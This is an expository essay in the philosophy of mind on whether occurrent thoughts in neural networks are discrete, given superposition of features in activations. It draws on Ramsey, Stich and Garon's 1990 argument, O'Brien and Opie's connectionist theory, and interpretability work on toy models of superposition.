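# Superposition in neural activations and whether occurrent thoughts are discrete

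## Occurrent thoughts, stored beliefs and what it means to be discrete

In the philosophy of mind, thoughts are discrete if each one is a separate state. Each can come or go while the person's other thoughts stay the same, and each can have effects that the others do not share. People take this for granted in everyday explanations of behaviour. If someone says that Maria left early because she remembered her dentist appointment, they attribute her leaving to one of the many thoughts she had that afternoon.

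Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, make the assumption look less safe. A network keeps everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works in this way, then there are no such things as beliefs. The debate that followed was mostly about stored beliefs. Both sides usually assumed that a network has one pattern of activity at a time and that each pattern corresponds to one thought. Later work on trained networks suggests that a single pattern often represents many contents, added together on the same units, which researchers call superposition. If they are right, the thoughts a network is having now (supposing it has any) may be no more separate than its stored beliefs.

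There are several possible responses to this. Each pattern may be one discrete thought. Occurrent thoughts may be blended, as stored beliefs are, or they may only look blended until someone finds the right way to read the pattern. Or thoughts may not need separate physical states.

### Attitudes, occurrent and standing

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears propositional attitudes. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. An attitude is the stance a person takes towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P". In "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life", Ahmed is the subject (S), hoping is the attitude (A), and "Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life" expresses the proposition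 (P). Somebody else might fear or doubt the same proposition.

The same entry illustrates the difference between occurrent and standing belief with Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind. He has the belief occurrently when it does, and the rest of the time it is a standing belief. Many philosophers call standing beliefs dispositional because they consist, at least in part, in a readiness to have the thought when something prompts it. Similarly, Corina can be someone who runs a six-minute mile even while she is asleep.

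Philosophers often use this distinction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they rarely discuss it in detail. If a belief is just a disposition, then a passing judgment is a manifestation of the belief and not strictly a belief itself. "Occurrent thought" is the safer term for what crosses Harry's mind, since it leaves open whether that thought is a belief.

In neural networks, an answer about whether stored beliefs are discrete does not automatically carry over to occurrent thoughts, or vice versa. It would carry over on a common picture of memory, in which a belief becomes occurrent when a stored representation is retrieved for use. Harry's mind, for example, stores a representation meaning that plaid ties are hideous, and he retrieves that same representation when the belief becomes occurrent. If the stored representations are separate items, so are the retrieved ones.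 But neural networks do not obviously store whole items that can be retrieved in this way.

### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the basic rule that one unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, a unit with activation 1 contributes 0.02 through a connection of weight 0.02. The receiving unit adds up these contributions and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that gives values near 0 for low totals and near 1 for high ones. The result is the receiving unit's activation, which then influences units further on. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

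Training sets the weights in all but very small networks. It starts from random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, over and over. For a language model, the first and longest stage of training uses the task of predicting the next piece of text, often over trillions of words (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Once training ends, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, while the activations change with every input.

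A neural network carries information in its activations and in its weights, and these may correspond to the two kinds of belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests in parentheses that a network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, had suggested more cautiously that standing beliefs may be explainable by the system's learning history and connection strengths, and occurrent beliefs by the current activation of its hidden units. Both offer this as a proposal about where to look, not as an experimental result.

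### Vectors, directions and the residual stream

An activation vector lists the activations of a group of units in a fixed order. Two units with activations 0.2 and 0.7 give the vector (0.2, 0.7), which is also a point on a plane, 0.2 across and 0.7 up. Three units give a point in three-dimensional space. No one can draw the space for several thousand units, but the arithmetic is the same.

A direction in such a space is an arrow of length one starting from zero. The dot product measures how far a vector extends along a direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The vector above, (0.2, 0.7), extends along the direction (0.6, 0.8) by 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8, which is 0.68. Along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the first direction, it extends by 0.16 − 0.42, or −0.26. These two numbers describe the point as fully as the original two, because 0.68 of the first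 arrow plus −0.26 of the second gives exactly (0.2, 0.7).

The dot product matters because networks already compute it. When a unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, it is taking the dot product of the incoming activation vector and its own weights. Researchers use the same operation to find out what a vector represents. If vectors extend far along some direction when the text is about Paris, and hardly at all otherwise, that direction is a candidate for the network's representation of Paris. Interpretability researchers call the content a feature, usually identify it with the direction, and call measuring how far a vector extends along that direction a linear readout.

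A feature does not need its own unit. In what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a localist scheme, each feature has one, so one unit represents "has hooves" and another represents "swims". In a distributed scheme, each feature is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Hidden units in trained networks mostly represent features in the second way.

Current language models are transformers, and their activation vectors have a particular layout. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text (only earlier ones, in models that generate text), and a feed-forward part, which works on each position alone. Each part computes a new vector and adds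 it to the one already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for a single position is

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. The running sum is the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). There is one vector for each position at each layer. A ten-token sentence in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 330 of them, counting the ten starting vectors.

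*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with classical feed-forward networks, in which each layer replaces the representation before it. In a transformer, what an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. Anything that one layer computes and a later layer uses must therefore be carried in these vectors, on the same units as everything else they carry. The model's output is also a readout of this kind. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the model rescales the final vector, takes its dot product with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into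 probabilities for the next token.

### The argument of 1990

Ramsey, Stich and Garon were writing about far smaller networks. They targeted folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want, and treated it as a theory that might turn out false. Eliminativism is the further claim that propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, do not exist.

Showing that a theory is false does not show that the things it describes don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Phlogiston and caloric fluid do not exist, because nothing in later chemistry and physics was enough like them to count as the same thing. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that no one has a general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart and that the verdict is bound to be a judgment call. Their strategy was to find something central to the ordinary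 idea of belief and then describe a network that contains nothing of the kind.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon held that common sense takes attitudes to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other attitudes and, ultimately, behaviour. They called this propositional modularity. To illustrate discreteness, they described Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. The story makes sense, though they allowed that a belief about car keys needs a background of other beliefs, and that learning one thing often brings other beliefs with it. Egan added that if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also loses the belief that he has unplugged something. Strictly speaking, then, it is doubtful that anyone ever loses just one belief, but she was still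 willing to grant that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity.

The case of Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal part of the idea. The butler has told Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying, but common sense supposes that there is normally a fact about which one he used. He may have used only his belief about the train, even though he has long believed that the hotel is closed. Desires work the same way. Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at the office. Only the second desire could have caused her to go, although the first would have been enough on its own.

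Many older models of memory fit this picture well. In a semantic network, a kind of diagram that psychologists used from the late 1960s, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts involved. Deleting a node leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. Only some nodes become active during a search, so there is a fact about which beliefs played a part.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A, which has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish. Ten were true (dogs have fur, fish have gills) and six were false (cats have gills, fish have fleas). They encoded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. For example, "dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. An output near 1 meant true and an output near 0 meant false. They stopped training when the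 output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified at least two propositions outside the training set, *cats have legs* as true and *cats have scales* as false.

If every unit in this network connects to every unit in the next tier, there are 68 weights, plus a constant called a bias for each of the five units beyond the input. The input for *dogs have fur* switches on eight of the sixteen input units, so 32 of the 64 first-tier weights contribute to the answer. The animal half of that input is also used for *dogs have fleas*, and the attribute half for *cats have fur*, so none of those 32 weights stores only the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in the network's answer.

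They then trained a Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, *fish have eggs*. In a semantic network, one could point to the node added for the new belief. Network B's weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of the difference could be identified as the new belief. They also concluded that any number of networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that these networks need not share any feature describable in connectionist terms, whereas in common-sense psychology the people who believe it form a natural psychological kind.

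Widespread differences between the weights of Networks A and B are not in themselves a sign that the seventeenth proposition is spread over the whole network. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that networks that begin from different random weights can end up with very different weights even after learning the same task equally well. It adds that such networks often divide up the space of hidden-unit activations in similar ways, which is a reason to look for what they have in common in their activations rather than their weights. The argument from Network A does not depend on the comparison with Network B, only on the fact that the same weights serve many propositions at once.

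Egan sets out the argument in four steps. The network has no discrete, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions. So the representation of a particular proposition cannot be said to play a causal role in the network's computation. But according to folk psychology, particular beliefs do play causal roles in particular episodes. So if networks like this are the best models of human cognition, folk psychology is false. The move from the first step to the second is the most likely to fail, since it assumes that a representation has to be a separate part to have effects, and Egan rejects it.

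Ramsey and colleagues argued that if certain connectionist models turn out to be right, then so does eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist. These models spread information widely over weights and biases, have hidden units that are hard to interpret as symbols, and are meant as theories of cognition itself, not of the machinery that runs some more sentence-like process. Ramsey and colleagues did not try to show that the human mind is like that, and thought it too early to tell. They pointed out that a reader who finds eliminativism preposterous can use the same argument against connectionism. They also conceded that finding a hidden discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, and they rejected, fairly briefly, the suggestion that activation patterns might be the beliefs.

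### Four tests of discreteness

Calling occurrent thoughts "discrete" can involve at least four requirements, and a network could meet some of them but not others. Two of these, separate presence and separate causal role, come from the 1990 paper. The other two, determinate division and propositional grain, specify what it takes for something to be what that paper calls a semantically interpretable state.

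*Separate presence* means that one content can come or go while the rest stay. Applied to occurrent thoughts instead of memories, the example of Henry and his keys becomes one in which Henry stops thinking about his keys but continues thinking whatever else he was thinking. Egan's qualification also applies here, so contents that follow trivially from one another may come and go together without counting against the test. For an activation vector, the test is whether some change removes one content and leaves the others as they were.

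*Separate causal role* means that one content can produce an effect while another is present but plays no part in it. This test is harder to pass for occurrent thoughts than for stored beliefs, because occurrent thoughts are already active. A stored belief may play no part simply because nothing called it to mind, which may be all that happened with Clouseau and the hotel. For occurrent thoughts, Clouseau would need to have both the hotel and the train in mind and draw his conclusion from the train alone. In a network, two contents would have to be present in the same activations, and a later step would have to respond to only one of them.

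*Determinate division* means that the contents present do not depend on the analyst's choices. This needs a separate test because the same vector can be described exactly in different ways. For example, (0.2, 0.7) can be described as 0.2 of the first unit and 0.7 of the second, or as 0.68 along one slanted direction and −0.26 along another. The arithmetic does not favour either description. If one of them gives the network's real contents, that must be because of some further fact, such as how later parts of the network use the vector. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson both held that rival schemes for attributing beliefs to someone can be equally good, with no fact about which is correct. On their view, a system could fail this test and still have beliefs.

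*Propositional grain* means that the units are things that can be true or false, such as *Paris is the capital of France*, rather than single concepts such as *Paris*. Chalmers gives a case in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system could be representing either *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, and even a complete list of its active concepts, each separately present and separately effective, would not settle which. Chalmers also wants to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since the same proposition can be a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. Propositional grain requires only that there be a proposition, whatever the system's attitude to it.

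## The view that each activation pattern is one discrete thought

Network A has four hidden units, so four numbers describe their activity at any moment. For "dogs have fur" the numbers were 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues report that quite a few people, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, took such lists to be the discrete states that the weights seemed to lack. Each proposition produces its own point in a four-dimensional space, so that point could be the network's encoding of the proposition, even if the weights that produce it don't store propositions separately.

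This proposal is a good account of occurrent thought. The pattern arises when someone gives the network the proposition, and it disappears when another proposition takes its place. The pattern also affects the network's answer. The output unit computes the answer from the four hidden activations, so if the network answers "true", a definite state led to that answer. The pattern corresponds to a whole proposition, not just to dogs or to fur.

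Ramsey and colleagues nevertheless found the proposal "singularly implausible", because they took it to be about lasting beliefs. Their readers had probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, without having used the belief that day, but an activation pattern lasts only while the network has the relevant input. People also have an enormous number of beliefs at once, whereas "at any given time a network exhibits at most one pattern of activation".

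This is a fair objection to treating patterns as standing beliefs, but it gives no reason to doubt that a pattern is discrete, and Ramsey and colleagues never deny that it is. The pattern for a proposition also shouldn't be equated with belief in it, because Network A produces a particular pattern for "cats have gills" too, and then classifies the proposition as false. At most, then, the pattern is the thought of cats having gills, which would still be an occurrent thought.

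Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a network could still have standing beliefs in the form of dispositions. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Similarly, Network A is always disposed to go to (21, 75, 73, 12) on receiving "dogs have fur", whatever its units are doing now. Some people added that the occurrent belief could be the pattern itself.

Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the dispositions last but denied that they are separate from one another. They thought it made no sense to say that Clouseau's disposition about the train had contributed to a reaction while the one about the hotel had not, because all the dispositions depend on the same weights.

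The exchange ended with patterns described as discrete but short-lived, and dispositions as lasting but inseparable. No one asked whether a single pattern might be several thoughts.

### One content per pattern

O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, built a theory of consciousness on this asymmetry. They began with Dennett's classification of information in computers in general, and illustrated it with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The symbols represent information explicitly because they are physical objects that have an interpretation and that the machine can read. Information the machine could write but has not yet written is potentially explicit. The know-how built into the part that reads and writes is tacit. O'Brien and Opie set aside Dennett's fourth category, whatever follows logically from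 the explicit information, because a consequence has no effects unless the machine can derive it.

They argued that the explicit representations in a neural network are stable activation patterns, in which the neurons fire at constant rates. Until the firing rates are constant, they thought, there is no determinate pattern to interpret. The weights hold the potentially explicit information, meaning every pattern that the network could produce from a suitable input. They also hold the tacit information, because they do the processing.

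According to O'Brien and Opie, a network's stored contents are superposed because each weight helps to store every stable pattern the network can generate. But they held that "no activation pattern ever represents more than one distinct content".

On their theory, conscious experience is identical with the brain's explicit representation of information. Each stable activation pattern is an experience, and its content is what the person experiences. Unconscious information is in the weights. A pattern therefore cannot have two contents. If it could superpose contents as weights do, superposition would no longer separate the unconscious from the conscious. It would also create a problem for the identity claim, because if one pattern carried both the look of a red patch and the sound of a trumpet, both experiences would be identical with that pattern and so with each other.

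People see, hear and feel things at the same time. O'Brien and Opie thought this happens because the brain has many networks, perhaps thousands, each with its own activation pattern. They found it implausible that a single pattern could encode everything a person is conscious of at one moment. Their evidence included the case of a woman who lost the ability to see motion after a vascular disorder damaged part of her cortex. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and she could not tell when the cup was full. Her perception of other visual attributes seemed normal, and she could still perceive movement by sound or touch.

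Appealing to many networks fixes a weakness in the 1990 picture. If a network has only one thought at a time, no second thought could remain when the first one goes, or stay idle while the first one acts, so it is hard even to test whether thoughts are separately present or have separate causal roles. With many networks, both tests make sense, and the woman who could not see motion is some evidence that brains can lose certain contents while keeping others.

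But those contents are sensory, and it is much less obvious that Clouseau's thoughts about the hotel and the train occupy different networks. O'Brien and Opie placed understanding in high-level networks that receive input from many sources, but that does not settle how many thoughts can occur in one such network at once. They also limited their theory to physical networks. They said that a program that simulates a network stores a description of the network's pattern, and is no more conscious than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. The claim that a pattern has only one content does not depend on this restriction.

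In a commentary on the article, the philosopher Chris Mortensen pointed out a problem with treating the two kinds of representation so differently. Suppose a therapist brings a patient's unconscious belief to consciousness. If the unconscious belief was a set of weights and the conscious one is an activation pattern, it is unclear what makes them the same belief. Mortensen proposed that the weights are the belief in both cases, and the pattern is only the consciousness of it. On that account, activation patterns could be discrete even if no belief is discrete.

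### From one point to one content

Hugh Clapin, another commentator, challenged the one-content rule. He imagined a network with two groups of input units that can receive two inputs at once and pass both to a single hidden layer. The pattern on the hidden layer would then represent both inputs. Clapin cited the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who had defined distributed representation by this kind of overlap. Van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, starts from the view that the brain distributes knowledge over neural activations as well as connection strengths, and concludes that distribution is essentially the superposition of contents.

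O'Brien and Opie admitted that the requirement of a single content was their own addition to Dennett's definition. But they thought Clapin had confused a pattern made by combining two input patterns, as in his network, with a pattern that has two contents. A pattern's content, they said, depends on its position among all the stable patterns the trained network can produce, and a pattern cannot have two positions at once.

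It is true that a pattern cannot be at two points. The trouble is that one point can carry two contents. Suppose a network has two hidden units whose activations can be negative. Rain adds (0.6, 0.8) to their activations and darkness adds (0.8, −0.6). The possible patterns are:

| Conditions | Hidden pattern | Readout with weights (0.6, 0.8) | Readout with weights (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and light | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
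| Rain only | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| Darkness only | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Rain and darkness | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |

The four points are different, as the argument requires. But a later unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 responds to rain whether or not it is dark, and one with weights 0.8 and −0.6 responds to darkness whether or not it is raining. Both hidden units contribute to both contents. We can infer from the uniqueness of (1.4, 0.2) that this total state differs from the network's others, but not how many contents it has.

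A defender could say that (1.4, 0.2) has a single content, that it is raining and dark. O'Brien and Opie already need some combined contents like this, since they hold that the basic elements of vision are colours at locations. But if joining contents with "and" is always allowed, the rule no longer separates patterns from weights. Network A's weights and biases also make up a single point, in a space with far more dimensions, and one could say that this point has one content, the conjunction of everything the network has learned. Yet nobody concludes that Network A has only one stored belief. To keep the asymmetry, a defender would have to explain why a conjunction counts as one content in the activations but many in the weights.

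Another way to save the rule is to count networks differently. If rain affected only the first hidden unit and darkness only the second, one could say that there were two small networks with one content each. This doesn't work in the rain example, because neither unit can be assigned to just one of the contents. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder held that superposition comes in degrees, and that measuring it depends on how one defines the representing resources.

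O'Brien and Opie's appeal to the whole range of a network's patterns does not settle whether each pattern has only one content either. They mention two techniques for mapping that range. Cluster analysis groups patterns by how close together they are, so each pattern gets one place, which fits the idea that it has one content. Principal components analysis finds the directions in which the patterns vary most and gives every pattern a score on each of them. A pattern with several scores could well have several contents. Their main example is NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units that converts English spelling into speech sounds. After training, differences between its patterns mirror differences between letter-to-sound correspondences. But NETtalk finds the sound for one letter at a time, so it was unlikely to need a pattern with two unrelated contents.

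In some networks, the same content also appears at many points in activation space. Jeffrey Elman trained a network to read words one after another and predict the next. Its context units record the hidden units' earlier responses, so the pattern for a word depends on the words before it. Stich (1994), reviewing a book by Andy Clark in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, quotes Clark's conclusion that every occurrence of a word has its own internal representation. If different points always had different contents, no two occurrences of "dog" would share a content in this network. It is more natural to say that they do share one, and that each pattern also carries information about the context. The pattern then has more than one content, or at least has one content whose parts can vary separately.

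Stich, who made the 1990 argument with two co-authors, also doubted whether Clark had explained what makes a hidden pattern a representation. The patterns change gradually during training, so it is unclear whether a network starts to represent something at a particular moment or represents it better and better. It is also unclear when a network misrepresents something. Knowing that each pattern is a unique point does not help with these questions. Even before training, with random weights, Network A would almost certainly send each of its sixteen propositions to a different point, and it would be odd to credit it with sixteen thoughts on that basis.

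Network A's patterns are also more complex than they look. A hidden unit's total input for "dogs have fur" is the sum of a contribution from the animal half of the input, a contribution from the attribute half, and a bias that is the same for every proposition. Changing "have fur" to "have fins" changes that total by the same amount whether the animal is a dog or a cat. The activation function then distorts these sums, so the final patterns need not show the same regularity. Each pattern could still be one thought if a thought can have parts.

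Network A can't be used to test whether a pattern could be two whole thoughts, because Ramsey and colleagues only ever gave it one proposition at a time, and its input units have no way to present two. Switching on all the units for "dogs have fur" and "fish have gills" together would set the animal half of the input to 11110011 and the attribute half to 00001111. "Dogs have gills" and "fish have fur" would produce exactly the same input. Each proposition matches one point in this network because of how its designers set up the input, so it would be a mistake to read that match as a general fact about activation patterns.

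## The view that occurrent thoughts are superposed just as stored beliefs are

If one activation pattern can carry several contents, a network's occurrent thoughts may be mixed together across its units, much as its stored beliefs are in its weights. Anyone looking for discrete thoughts in the activations would then face the problem that Ramsey and colleagues raised about memory. How serious the problem is depends on the meaning of "superposition", which philosophers and interpretability researchers have used differently.

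### Two definitions

Tim van Gelder defines two contents as superposed if the same resources represent both of them. The resources can be units, when several items are patterns over one set of units, or weights, when one set of weights stores several associations. Van Gelder was trying to say what makes a representation distributed, and he wanted a stronger condition than the common one, that each item takes up many units. As LibreTexts points out, a mental image would meet the common condition because it extends over a large area of the cortex, yet it would be odd to call an image distributed in the connectionist sense.

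Activations can be superposed in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, patterns share resources even if only one occurs at a time, as when Network A's sixteen propositions all produce patterns on the same four hidden units. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, van Gelder meant the stronger sense, in which a single point in the space of possible patterns represents many contents simultaneously. The encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* cites 1979 work by Murdock for this kind of case. Only the stronger sense bears on whether the thoughts present at a given moment are discrete. O'Brien and Opie could accept the weaker one, because they thought that each pattern in a network was the only one on its units while it lasted.

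*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition in interpretability research. A network has features in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, with one dimension normally counted for each unit in the activation vector. In a vector of 1,000 units, at most 1,000 directions can be at right angles to one another. The direction of a 1,001st feature can't be at right angles to all the others, so a linear readout of one feature also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with its own, an error called interference.

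The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter version with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder (a procedure that computes feature values from the vector) must recover every feature's value to within a stated error. The second condition excludes cases where the network uses so many directions that the values can't be recovered.

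The two definitions give different answers in the earlier example of rain and darkness. Both hidden units carry both contents, so the contents are superposed in van Gelder's sense. They are not superposed in the interpretability sense, because there are only two features in two dimensions and their directions are at right angles. Contents can't be superposed in the interpretability sense without also being superposed in van Gelder's, because if two directions have a nonzero dot product, at least one unit must take part in both.

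### Polysemantic units and composition

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, in which a single unit responds to several unrelated things. Both units in the rain example are polysemantic, but only because the two directions don't line up with the units. Shi and colleagues explain that rotating such a code to line up with the units would give each unit one feature, with no loss of information.

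The survey by Shi and colleagues describes work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic units also occur in networks with at least as many units as features. Random starting weights sometimes push several features towards the same unit, and training can leave them there. The survey also reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and found a coherent theme about as often for randomly chosen directions as for real neurons, which is a reason for caution about the labels people give to units.

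In an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023), Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, distinguishes two things people mean by distributed representation, superposition and composition. He borrows some examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. A local code has one neuron for each coloured shape, sixteen in all. A compositional code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, and represents a red circle by switching on "red" and "circle". A dense code needs only four neurons, because four neurons have sixteen on-off patterns, one for each coloured shape.

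The compositional and dense codes both spread an object over several neurons, but Olah argues that they are different, competing strategies. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 patterns, and ten features that can occur in any combination use all of them. If no two contents ever occur together, the same neurons can represent 1,024 contents, although reading them out then takes more than a weighted sum.

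So a network can have a great deal of superposition and still represent only one content at a time. In the dense code, for example, the contents share every neuron, yet each pattern represents exactly one coloured shape. O'Brien and Opie said that activation patterns in general represent one content each. For several contents to be present at once, the network also needs some composition.

Olah thinks limited composition can coexist with superposition. An object has only one colour, so the colours never need to combine with one another and can share neurons. In one of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but a green square is still a combination of two features. More generally, if only a few features are ever active together, many of the possible combinations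 never occur, and the network can use the space they would have taken for additional features.

### The toy model

Several people had suggested that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show it happening. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, which the network has to squeeze into a shorter vector $h$ of $m$ units and then reconstruct:

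$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of the weight matrix $W$ is the direction of one feature, so $h$ is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value. $W^{\top}h$ is a linear readout of every feature at once, using the same directions. The network then adds a constant to each readout (the corresponding entry of $b$) and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring the reconstruction $x'$ close to $x$, with errors on important features counting for more.

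Because the experimenters generated the data, they knew what the features were. Each feature was zero with some probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. One experiment used 20 features and five units, and each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. A version of the network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions.

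A calculation by Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity favours superposition. It involves two on-off features, each active independently with probability $p$, and a single unit to represent them. If the unit represents only the first feature and the network always outputs 0 for the second, the expected squared error is $p$. The two features can instead share the unit, with the first adding 1 to its value and the second subtracting 1. A ReLU on the unit's value then recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they cancel out and both readings are wrong. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. When $p$ is 5 per cent, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

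In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 units, Elhage and colleagues found that the features formed regular shapes. They measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself. For directions of length one, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared dot products with every feature, including itself. Each feature in an opposite pair therefore gets 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The other values clustered around 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, a shape with eight corners. They suspected that some of this neatness was peculiar to their model, and wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks.

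The toy model clearly demonstrates superposition in the interpretability sense, but it is much weaker evidence that contents are present together. In one experiment, five features, each active 5 per cent of the time, formed a pentagon on two units. At that rate, about 98 per cent of inputs have at most one active feature. The features could overlap because they were so rarely active at the same time.

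### Three directions in a plane

A simple example with three features on two units shows what happens when superposed features are active at the same time. The features' directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5. If each active feature adds its direction once, the linear readouts are as follows.

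| Active features | Activation vector | Readout of first | Readout of second | Readout of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the other two readouts are negative and a ReLU sets them to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. With two active, a ReLU still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel, and the vector is the same as if no features were active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell these last two cases apart.

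In the rain example, the readout for rain stayed at 1 whether or not it was dark. Here the first feature's readout falls from 1 to 0.5 when the second feature is added, and to 0 when the third is added, so the features fail the test of separate presence. It is as if Henry were thinking about his lunch and his train, then remembered his car keys and lost all three thoughts.

Partial losses are possible as well. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red made of one third red alone gives the vector (1/3, 0). So does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. If at most two of the colours are ever active, every vector has only one interpretation, but salmon and white can't be represented.

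Three directions in a plane are an extreme case. The Welch bound gives the lowest possible value for the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. For three directions in two dimensions it is 0.5, which the triangle achieves. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.03, so interference between any two features could in principle be very slight. But twenty active neighbours that each contribute 0.03 with the same sign shift a readout by 0.6.

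### Evidence from trained language models

In a trained language model nobody knows the features in advance, so the evidence is less direct. The clearest case is the last step, which uses one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Models commonly have many more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues that treats each token as a feature. In a toy model, this superposition makes the prediction error fall in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, and measurements on open language models fitted that pattern. The analysis did not cover the earlier layers, where most of the processing happens.

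According to Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models that respond to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. No single neuron picked out the compound reliably. For one compound, adding the activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. This is what a feature in superposition should look like, though Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

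Word vectors are another source of evidence. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the finding that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses. The vector for "tie", for example, has one component near words for clothing and another near words for competition records. These are stored vectors, but a transformer's residual stream starts from vectors like them. If those starting vectors are also mixtures, the activations contain both senses from the start, even when the text is about only one.

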